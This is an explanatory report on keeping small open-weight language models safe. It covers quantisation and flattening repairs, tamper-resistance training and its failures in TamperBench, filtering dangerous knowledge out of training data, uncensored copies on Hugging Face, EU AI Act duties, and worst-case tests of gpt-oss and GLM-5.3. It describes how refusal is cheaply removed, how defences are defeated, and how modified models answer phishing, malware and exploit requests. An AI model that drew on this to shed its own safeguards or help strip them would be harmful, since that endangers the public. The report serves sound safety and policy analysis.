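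Ordinary training follows the slope of the loss at the current weights, which gives little information about the loss at nearby weights. Liu and colleagues add a short second stage that shifts the weights slightly in a random direction and measures the loss, does the same in the opposite direction, then moves the weights towards whichever side had the lower loss. Repeating this with new random directions lowers the average loss around the current weights. The procedure is too slow to teach refusal from scratch, so it follows 100 steps of ordinary safety training. It concentrates on the layers where noise and rounding damage safety most.

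The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3 8B, averaged over Liu and colleagues' three ways of scoring the same replies.

| Version | Unquantised | 4-bit weights | 4-bit weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 10.8% | 20.7% | 34.7% |
| After ordinary safety training | 6.6% | 10.3% | 23.8% |
| After the flattening stage | 6.8% | 8.8% | 19.1% |

Rounding the released model's weights raised attack success by 9.9 points. The rise was 3.8 points after ordinary safety training and 2.0 after the flattening stage. Flattening helped, but most of the improvement came from the additional refusal training. This agrees with the audits of quantised models, in which models that refused reliably before quantisation often lost less safety.

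A control experiment suggests that flattening helps beyond the effect of extra training. Under every disturbance tested, attack success was lower after ten steps of flattening than after ten more steps of ordinary training. The evidence for concentrating on certain layers is weaker. With 4-bit weights, attack success was lower when all layers were flattened (6.9%) than with the targeted version (8.8%), but the targeted version had the lower rate when activations were also rounded.

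The flattening stage took two and a half minutes, compared with 19 for the ordinary training, and used about a third as much memory. Across the two stages, average accuracy on 11 general tests fell from 67.8% to 66.6%. Liu and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, so some of the gain could come from the model refusing more requests of every kind.

For a maker who publishes weights, flattening has one advantage over Q-resafe and SPECTRA, because other people will quantise the model in ways the maker can't predict and may never run a repair. If flattening works as intended, it makes the model less sensitive to the errors in those builds, including the unlucky error patterns Kaya found in particular builds.

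### Training against deliberate removal

Someone who wants to remove refusal can skip the repairs or retrain the repaired weights. A defence against that person must be in the weights before release and survive training designed to defeat it.

Tamper-resistant training treats this as two optimisation problems, one inside the other. Write W for the weights that the maker releases and A(W) for the weights after an attacker has retrained them. The attacker solves the inner problem, which is to find changes to W that make the model comply. The maker solves the outer one, choosing W to minimise:

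loss on useful tasks at W + λ × safety loss at A(W)

The safety loss is low when the model still refuses after the attack, and λ sets how much ability the maker will give up for safety. The maker can't know the attack A in advance, so training simulates it. The program copies the model, briefly retrains the copy on harmful data, and measures how much refusal the copy has lost. It then adjusts the original so that the same retraining would weaken refusal less, and repeats the process with other simulated attacks.

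The simulation is also the weak point, because a real attacker can train for longer or in a different way. Every adjustment requires a round of retraining, so the simulated attacks have to be short, and they cover only the kinds of attack the maker thought of.

The best-known method of this kind is TAR (tampering attack resistance). Papers that introduce such defences often report that they survive thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), as finding that the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites 2024 durability tests by Qi and others in which TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning. The defended model also wrote less fluently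 and lost unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their own experiments, calling it "computationally expensive and delicate".

In *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues ran the same nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama 3 8B that other groups had trained to resist tampering. A scorer rated each reply to a harmful request from 0 to 1, according to whether it complied and how specific and convincing it was. For each model and attack, the researchers searched for the version of the attack that weakened the model's safety most, but counted it only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, an attack could look successful even if it had destroyed much of the model's general ability. For example, one unrestricted attack cut Qwen3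 8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

All 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Preliminary tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar scores, which suggests that size does not protect against tampering.

The TAR version of Llama 3 8B did best of the five defended models, but its worst harmfulness score was only 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. Even before tampering, it scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, and some came from answers in the wrong format. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR to three models themselves, average harmfulness after deliberate attacks fell from 0.85 to 0.79 in one model and didn't improve in the other two.

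They also applied six other defences to the same three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Two of these defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to 7–9% without preventing harmful answers.

Some of these defences did better against a much weaker attack, which trained the model briefly on data that was only 2% harmful. After the researchers tuned a defence called Booster, harmfulness under this attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07 in Qwen3 8B, but only to 0.41 in Llama 3 8B. Against the full-strength attack, every tuned defence still scored 0.82 or more. Another defence, CRL, reduced the average harm from harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but made no difference to the average for deliberate attacks.

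These methods have so far failed to achieve their aim. They may still help an honest developer whose training data contains a few bad examples, a problem that Q-resafe and frozen layers also address. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says it is not yet clear whether anyone can make a model resistant enough to create a meaningful barrier to misuse. It adds that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models include no tampering tests, so users mostly have to rely on outside tests like *TamperBench*.

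### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tested data filtering as a safeguard by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The models had the same design, but the researchers filtered some models' training data to remove text about biology that could help someone make a weapon.

The filter begins with a list of keywords. The strict version removed every document that contained at least two of them, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main part of training. A milder version, used for the final stage of training, ran a classifier on the flagged documents and kept those classified as harmless, which were nearly half. The strict version therefore evidently removes a lot of ordinary science. The classifier added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

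The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that scores each possible answer separately, so that the model never sees the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

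O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its own activations when it processes harmful text. Even fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles quickly undid its effect, though the same fine-tuning did not give the filtered models dangerous knowledge.

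This is by far the strongest evidence of tamper resistance for any of these methods, but the 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs, so a determined group could train for longer. It would also have to find the right texts and train on them, which takes more knowledge than removing refusal does.

The researchers found no loss of general ability on tests of common sense, reading and academic subjects outside biology. But their models had no chat training and were not built to compete with the best models of their size. A filtered model might also be a worse assistant for a doctor or biology student in ways these tests would not detect.

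Filtering protects least when the prompt contains the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models answered well because they could still read and reason about the text. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models largely prevented this, but no combination of defences held up when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

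They point out that a person who can look up the information may not need a model to provide it. That is a fair reply when a single document contains the answer, but it is less reassuring when the model is an agent that can search the web and combine what it finds, as small models increasingly can.

Filtering training data is also unsuitable for preventing many kinds of misuse. Writing a fake text message from a bank, for example, takes no specialist knowledge, so a maker would have to remove much of ordinary language from the data to prevent it. The only protections on the device against such requests are refusal and a filter outside the model.

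### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, tried to filter out a skill rather than a body of facts. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, has nearly 3 trillion parameters, about a thousand times as many as Apple's AFM 3 Core, and is far too large for a phone or laptop. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data and measured the effect with its own test of how well a model exploits real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the released model solved 81%.

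The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. Further training would have raised the score by 57.2 points, but removing the material reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The released model is still far better at hacking than Kimi K3.

The filtering came late in training, which may partly explain its small effect. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of K3 with much more post-training, so K3's pretraining was already complete. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot removed security data from mid-training, a later stage that uses selected text, and from reinforcement learning. Anything K3 had learned about hacking during pretraining would have remained.

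Hacking skill is also harder to separate from useful work than knowledge of particular viruses is. Moonshot kept its general coding tasks, and a model that is good at finding and fixing bugs has most of the skills it needs to exploit them. A developer could probably lower the score further only by making the model worse at programming, which is the main ability Moonshot advertises.

Moonshot said it wanted to avoid extending what freely available models can do, a more modest aim than making the model unable to hack. The filtering achieved this aim. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, slightly above the released Kimi model but below the unfiltered version. The scores don't show how much retraining would restore the missing 9.5 points, which may not be much in a model that already solves four tasks in five.

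### What researchers have tried at phone size

Researchers have tested hardly any of these methods on a model that fits comfortably on a phone. The results for Q-resafe, SPECTRA and flatter training all come from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Hossain and colleagues applied defences against tampering only to 8-billion-parameter models. At 4.5 bits per weight, even the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance* would take up about 3.9 GB, which suits a laptop but is more than twice the size of a 3-billion-parameter model. *TamperBench* includes models as small as 0.6 billion parameters, but only to show that attackers can tamper with them.

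Filtering is the exception, as O'Brien and colleagues cite several studies of it in models below 2 billion parameters. Most of these concerned toxic text rather than dangerous knowledge. In the study closest to their own, Lee and others (2025) trained models of up to 500 million parameters on filtered data and attacked them with up to 500 steps of fine-tuning. That is a twentieth of the number in *Deep Ignorance*, so the evidence for small models is more limited.

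There is no obvious reason why filtering the training data would stop working in a smaller model, which has less room for stray facts. Filtering would take up a larger share of the total computation, because the filter has to read the same text however small the model is. For a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the same data, the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* would use about 6% as much computation as training. A developer that trains a family of models could filter the text once and reuse it for all of them.

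It is harder to predict how well the repairs would work on small models. The largest safety losses from quantisation have mostly appeared in models with 3 billion parameters or fewer, so these models have more to gain from repair. But their refusal directions seem less separate from one another, and an edit like SPECTRA's might cause more over-refusal in them. Testing this would take little compute, since Q-resafe took 1.2 GPU-hours on a 7-billion-parameter model and a model that fits on a phone should need less.

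## Modified copies in circulation and who answers for them

People who remove refusal from an open-weight model often publish the result, so others who don't know how to retrain a model can download one that complies. Most of these modified copies are on Hugging Face, which also hosts the originals. Under the EU's AI Act, someone who publishes such a copy rarely takes on the legal duties of a model's maker, and for small models those duties don't include keeping refusal intact.

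### How many copies there are

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for 18 terms, such as "uncensored" and "jailbreak", that uploaders use to advertise missing safeguards. By 9 September 2025, the search had found 8,608 repositories (pages that hold a model's files, sometimes in several builds) from 1,303 accounts. These repositories make up less than half a percent of the more than 2 million models on the site.

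The true number of modified models could be lower or higher. The search terms included "roleplay" and "unlock", which could bring in models whose refusals nobody had changed. Many repositories are also repackaged versions of someone else's model, and one account hosts 1,593 of them. But a keyword search misses any copy that its uploader doesn't advertise. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) instead traced which models people had fine-tuned, merged or compressed from which others, and reports more than 11,000 uncensored models.

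In Sokhansanj's data, the number of new copies grew fastest in the second half of 2024, with waves after major open models were released. Growth had slowed by the end of the study, perhaps because companies were releasing fewer notable models to modify. Llama models account for about half of the collection. After March 2025, Qwen's share of new copies rose from 16.6% to 32.1% and Gemma's from 4.2% to 11.9%. Sokhansanj suggests that Gemma attracts modifiers because its range of sizes lets them choose one to suit particular hardware.

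The most common model size in the repositories is about 8 billion parameters, with smaller peaks at 3 and 13 billion. More than half of the repositories (53.5%) contain files in GGUF, the format for running models on ordinary computers, but repositories labelled as quantised received only 10.1% of the downloads. Most downloads were therefore of larger, unquantised files. Some people may be quantising those files for their own machines after downloading them, but the download figures don't measure this. Sokhansanj also took the precision from labels without checking the files.

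### What 43 million downloads mean

The repositories had 43.1 million downloads in total, excluding the 837 repositories without download data. The top 20 accounts received 85.8% of the downloads, and the top five received 60.6%. Most of these accounts seem to belong to individuals or small teams. For comparison, the original Qwen2.5 7B chat model had 38.4 million downloads.

Hugging Face publishes download counts for each repository but not for each person, so they don't show how many people use a model. Someone who rents a new cloud machine every day and loads the same model each time could account for hundreds of downloads. The count can also understate use, because one downloaded file can run for years and pass from person to person. It also leaves out downloads from other websites, though Sokhansanj thinks few people get these models elsewhere. Use through paid online services is probably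 small, since OpenRouter, which sells access to models from many companies, offered only one uncensored model among 529.

The count also doesn't show what people want the models for. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* cites earlier research that found criminals increasingly ran malicious services on uncensored models. That is evidence of some misuse, but not of how common misuse is among people who download the models.

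Downloads are so concentrated that Hugging Face could cut off most of them by closing 20 accounts. The effect might not last, since anyone who already has the files could upload them again.

### Whether the copies do what their labels promise

Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 modified models and 5 unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. One poorly aligned model, which complied with 39%, raised the unmodified average; the other four averaged about 14%. On requests for harmful instructions, such as phishing scripts, compliance rose from almost nothing in the unmodified models to more than 75% in the modified ones.

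These rates include vague, partial answers, and the test didn't check whether any instructions would work. Only about 3% of the modified models' replies were errors or nonsense, which Sokhansanj takes as a sign that removing refusal does little harm to their abilities. A model can write fluent sentences and still be wrong, so this is weak evidence on its own, though the experiments on refusal directions support the same conclusion. The selection also favoured the largest recent model in each family, so the results apply more to models for powerful home computers than to those for phones.

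An earlier preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild* gave compliance rates of 74.1% and 18.8%. For the journal version, Sokhansanj tested several judge models against 300 hand-labelled replies and replaced the original judge, which matched 89.0% of the labels, with one that matched 99.7%. The change probably explains part of the difference in rates between the versions, but both support the main result.

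### Hugging Face's policy and one removal

Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 modified models in July 2026. This newer figure covers only three labels, so it doesn't show that the number has fallen since 2025.

Hugging Face's content policy bans material "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to the copy archived in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. The company can remove files or suspend accounts that break the rules. The policy dates from April 2025, and ConductAtlas had recorded no change to it by October 2026.

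As Stokel-Walker points out, someone who removes a model's safeguards hasn't necessarily designed it for an attack. A copy that answers every request, including requests for malware, might therefore be acceptable unless it is advertised as a hacking tool. An uploader can easily get around a rule that depends on advertising by renaming the file.

The one removal that Stokel-Walker describes fits this reading of the policy. In early October, Hugging Face took down a modified copy of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model. The uploader had explicitly marketed the copy for offensive cyber operations. Other modified models from the same uploader stayed up, as did several that other people promoted for cyberattacks. The makers of one of those say it produced working ransomware when they tested it. Hugging Face didn't answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed only the one copy.

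The company's record on image tools suggests that a clearer rule might not be enough. Its policy forbids sexual content created without explicit consent, yet Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found tools for making it on the site in June 2026. A month later, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) described a European watchdog's audit. Seven of nine leading image tools would undress a woman when given a plain prompt, and only 3% of the tools audited had any moderation.

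*Synthetic media and AI tools*, from the software-sharing site GitHub, bans projects that are designed to create, or encourage people to create, child sexual abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or intimate images without consent. GitHub considers a project's configuration and marketing when it decides whether the project breaks these rules.

### Security experts and the people who remove refusal

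Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the collection is "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but offering finished copies makes misuse easier for people who couldn't or wouldn't do that work. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, worries that open models are now almost as good as the best closed ones. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request once its safety restrictions were removed.

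The developer of one removal tool calls refusal training "censorship" and says removing it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". The developer also claims that most demand comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same dispute. Woodward accepts that security professionals can use these models to investigate vulnerabilities. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks and points out that nobody can control a model after its release.

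Andrew Arditi, whose work on the refusal direction helped make removing refusals practical, told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn". 何 reports that Arditi wants researchers to look for ways to customise models without removing nearly every safeguard.

The developer may be right about demand, but download counts can't confirm it, and they can't show that most users are criminals either. The strength of Woodward's point about convenience depends on how much harm the convenience adds, not on those counts. The amount of added harm is also central to whether makers should release capable small models at all.

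WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that members of the US House of Representatives watched a demonstration of modified models in April 2026. Representative Andy Ogles was frightened by how readily available they were on "kind of the black market", although people can get them from ordinary public websites.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the provider. The provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer who uploads a model to a public repository is its provider, and the company that runs the repository is not.

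Someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change makes a significant difference to its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's working test uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, measured in FLOP:

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original

A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. Fine-tuning usually leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so the test only requires comparing token counts. Apple pretrained its 3-billion-parameter model on about 14 trillion tokens. A modifier would have to train it on roughly another 4.7 trillion tokens to become its provider.

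Removing refusal takes far less compute than that. Even when O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach their filtered models a missing subject, they used only 0.06% as many tokens as in pretraining. Suppressing a refusal direction needs hardly any training. If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold, which for ordinary models is a third of 10²³ FLOP. Removing refusal also takes far less compute than this.

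The Commission expects a modification that uses this much compute to change a model significantly. It made the threshold relative to avoid discouraging people from modifying small models, and it acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet it. Although compute is a reasonable proxy for new knowledge or skill, it is a poor measure of how much of its refusal behaviour a model has lost.

The test is only indicative, so a lawyer could argue that stripping the safeguards from one of the most advanced models significantly changes its systemic risk, however little compute it took. That argument would be harder to make for a small model that the Commission doesn't class as a systemic risk.

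Becoming a provider would also change little for someone who modifies a small model. Their duties would cover only the modification, and they would mainly have to document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the new training data. None of these duties would require them to preserve the model's refusal behaviour.

### Why most small models avoid the stricter rules

The Commission sets two main compute thresholds. The table shows the usual position, though it can make exceptions.

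| Training compute | Usual status | Main duties of the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²³ FLOP | Not a general-purpose model | None under these rules |
| Between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP | General-purpose model | Technical documentation, information for app makers, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | General-purpose model with systemic risk | All of the above, plus safety evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |

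The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes 10²³ FLOP as typical for a model with one billion parameters and a large training set. By the same rule of thumb, Apple's model took 6 × 3 billion × 14 trillion, or about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP. That is above the first threshold but only about a fortieth of the second. A 3-billion-parameter model would need over 550 trillion training tokens to reach the second threshold. A model the size of FunctionGemma, with 270 million parameters, would need about 62 trillion to reach the first.

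The Commission can also designate a model as posing a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. An exceptional small model could therefore come under the stricter rules despite its low training compute.

The Act exempts providers of open-source models from some duties, unless the model has systemic risk. They don't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, prepare information for app makers or, if they are outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use. The licence must let people use, modify and share the model, and the provider can't charge for it.

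The exemption therefore mostly removes paperwork. Only makers of models with systemic risk must test for dangers and reduce them, so the maker of an ordinary small model has no such duty, even if the model is closed. These rules don't require that maker to train the model to refuse, let alone to make refusal hard to remove.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently. They also don't affect other laws, so someone who uses a modified copy to commit fraud is still liable for it.

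Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that lack reasonable measures to prevent them from creating child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the ban covers images, video and audio. It therefore wouldn't apply to a language model that produced only text, even if the model had lost its refusals.

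### What a licence can add

A maker can try to control modified copies through its licence. Hugging Face says in its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* that it promotes "responsible AI" licences, which restrict harmful uses. A maker could also forbid users to remove safeguards. However, many popular licences, including the one on Qwen4-35B-A3B, let users modify the model freely, so removing refusal doesn't in itself breach them.

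In the EU, a model maker whose licence bans removing safeguards could lose its open-source exemption. The Commission says that an open-source licence must let anyone alter the model without restrictions, but it allows proportionate safety terms that limit use in areas with a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A term against using the model to build weapons would probably qualify. A term against removing refusal restricts modification rather than use, and the Commission's examples of acceptable and unacceptable terms don't make clear whether it would qualify.

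There is little public evidence that anyone enforces licence terms against modified models. The closest reported case concerned political use of a synthetic voice, not refusal behaviour. A co-founder of Hugging Face removed a model that imitated the Chinese president singing, partly because it broke the terms of the software behind it. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that similar models of Joe Biden stayed up.

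Rights holders can ask Hugging Face to take down material that infringes their intellectual property, so a model's maker with a suitable licence could try to have a modified copy removed this way. Suing the uploader would be harder, because accounts don't have to show a real name. Sokhansanj could only tentatively identify the person behind one of the most prolific accounts.

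## The argument about releasing capable small models

The makers of most small models have no legal duty to keep refusal intact, so they largely decide for themselves what to release. The case for restraint has five premises:

1. Nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them.
2. People can remove refusal from those weights cheaply.
3. A maker should therefore judge a release by what the model can do without refusal.
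4. Judged that way, some small models add serious risk to what existing tools and information already allow.
5. That added risk outweighs the benefits of releasing them.

If all five are true, makers should withhold those models or change them before release. Most of the dispute is about the claim that small models add serious risk. That claim looks false for most small models in late 2026, but the best ones keep improving, so it may soon become true.

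### Copies that nobody can recall

A company that runs a model on its own servers keeps some control over it. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) explains that Anthropic screens requests to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts. No company can do either with a model that people have downloaded. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, acknowledged that it would have no control over how people used or modified GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

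An unwanted model might fall out of use if Hugging Face takes it down or a better one appears, but someone who wants it for a particular harmful purpose can keep their copy, which remains just as capable.

Removing refusal costs very little compared with building a model. Qi and colleagues undid most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training for less than a dollar. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, which is far too large for a phone or laptop. Many people don't need to spend even that, because others publish modified copies.

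Better defences could make removal expensive one day, but none of those in *TamperBench* withstood every attack.

### Judging a model without its refusals

Makers of open-weight models have often estimated the danger of a release by measuring how often the model refuses. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticise this approach because it tests only the released version, which a determined attacker can change. In their experiment with gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, the released version scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After the researchers trained it to comply and to research the subject, it beat the experts, who scored about 20%.

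The best objection to judging a release only by its worst case is that most people never modify a model. Default refusal protects a child using a homework app, or someone in distress who asks a phone for a way to hurt themselves. It may also deter someone with a passing bad idea, who would have to find a modified copy to pursue it. Under that standard, the maker gets no credit for these protections and so has no reason to train the model to refuse.

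That is true, but the protection is patchy. Before any modification, the small models that Shi and colleagues tested gave harmful answers to between 29% and 40% of malicious requests from real conversations. Little is known, too, about how many people give up after a refusal and how many reword the request.

A model's maker should choose tests according to the harm. Refusal rates matter for harms that come from large numbers of ordinary users, such as harassment or bad advice in a crisis. For harms that one determined person could cause, such as releasing a virus or breaking into a hospital's network, the maker should assume that the person has removed the model's refusals. The argument for restraint is mostly about these severe harms, so its third premise needs to hold only for them.

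### What marginal risk leaves out

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools and information already allow. A simple way to write it is:

expected extra harm = people who try × (success rate with the model − success rate without it) × harm per success

Suppose 1,000 people attempt some crime and a new model raises their success rate from 1.0% to 1.4%, so that four more of them succeed. If the crime is a fraud that costs each victim €500, the extra harm is €2,000. The same increase would be an excellent reason not to release the model if each success could start an epidemic.

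The success rate without the model includes the help people can already get from other models. This strengthens the case for releasing small models, because larger open-weight ones are usually available and more capable. Meta made this kind of comparison when it tested Muse Glimmer against Kimi K3.

Marginal risk is a weak measure because the baseline rises with each more capable release. If ten makers in turn release models that each score 2 points higher than the last on a test of dangerous skills, every maker can truthfully report a small marginal risk, even though the score has risen by 20 points. Wallace and colleagues give this as a reason to also consider absolute risk, which is how dangerous a model is regardless of what else exists.

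### The worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. The smaller one takes up about 12 GB at 4.5 bits per weight, so it runs on a laptop with enough memory.

Before the release, Wallace and colleagues simulated a well-funded attacker. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, enough to retrain the model extensively but not to build one like it. They trained the larger model to comply with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to 0% without harming its general abilities. Then they trained one version to be as good as possible at biology and another to be as good as possible at hacking.

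OpenAI compares such results with its "High capability" threshold. A model reaches this threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below the threshold. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the others. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, another open-weight model, with web access.

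Extra training barely improved gpt-oss's hacking. No version of it did better than o3, and no model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early, which training on security puzzles did little to fix.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the larger model did not reach High capability in either field. Another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests.

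The comparison with other open models probably overstates what gpt-oss added. Wallace and colleagues gave their own model extra training and left the rivals as they were, so the rivals' worst case could be higher than the comparison showed. However, they say that their training data was fairly limited and their tools simple, so a real attacker might get more out of the model. OpenAI was also assessing a product it wanted to release, although SecureBio ran some of the tests.

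They did all this with the 120-billion-parameter model, so the smaller version, which runs on a laptop, had no worst-case test of its own. It is less capable than the larger model, so it would be surprising if the same training made it more dangerous. The result is decent evidence that a leading laptop model added little serious risk in August 2025. But Wallace and colleagues warn that if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open models could reach High capability.

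### 153 novices in a laboratory

High capability is defined by how much a model helps novices, but the gpt-oss tests measured how well the model itself answered questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 participants with minimal laboratory experience had access to a real laboratory for eight weeks in summer 2025. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. The AI group could choose among the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

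The tasks represented the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and used a virus that isn't known to cause disease. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

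The lack of a significant difference is limited evidence that AI didn't help. Hong and colleagues designed the trial expecting success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Their analysis of all the tasks together is more informative. They estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have made no difference or even hindered people slightly, but an effect much larger than 2.6-fold is unlikely. The AI group also got further through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, so some benefit seems more likely than none.

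In the participants' chat records, models often gave incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. This may explain why the benefit was modest, since novices may not have known enough to notice the errors. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because watching someone handle cells teaches things that are hard to put into words.

RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* reaches a much more worrying conclusion. It found that three models from 2024, including the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, gave accurate guidance when questioned about work relevant to making dangerous viruses. This may be consistent with the trial, because RAND assessed what the models wrote, whereas Hong and colleagues measured what beginners managed to do with such text. A trained biologist could presumably do more with the same text,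 so the trial is less reassuring about people who already have some skill.

The trial used only models that ran in data centres, but it may still be the closest thing to a direct test of today's best laptop models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that models that can run on a single gaming graphics card trail the best models by 6 to 12 months. If that still holds, the best small models of 2026 are roughly as capable as those Hong and colleagues used. A novice using a small model that didn't refuse would then get modest help at most, and less from one small enough to run on a phone. The trial can't support the same conclusion about the small models of 2027, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case even for the time of the trial.

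### GLM-5.3 and hacking

The best evidence of serious marginal risk from an open-weight model concerns hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete software exploits by itself. Anthropic restricted access to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study for Anthropic, compares the two models.

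In the ExploitBench test, a model must build a complete exploit for a known flaw in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a second test, with 100 tasks in other open-source software, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%. Vonk notes that Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero on this second test, and that Anthropic interprets the change as crossing a threshold.

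Four successes in 100 tasks would be weak evidence for that on their own. But one of Anthropic's researchers also had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

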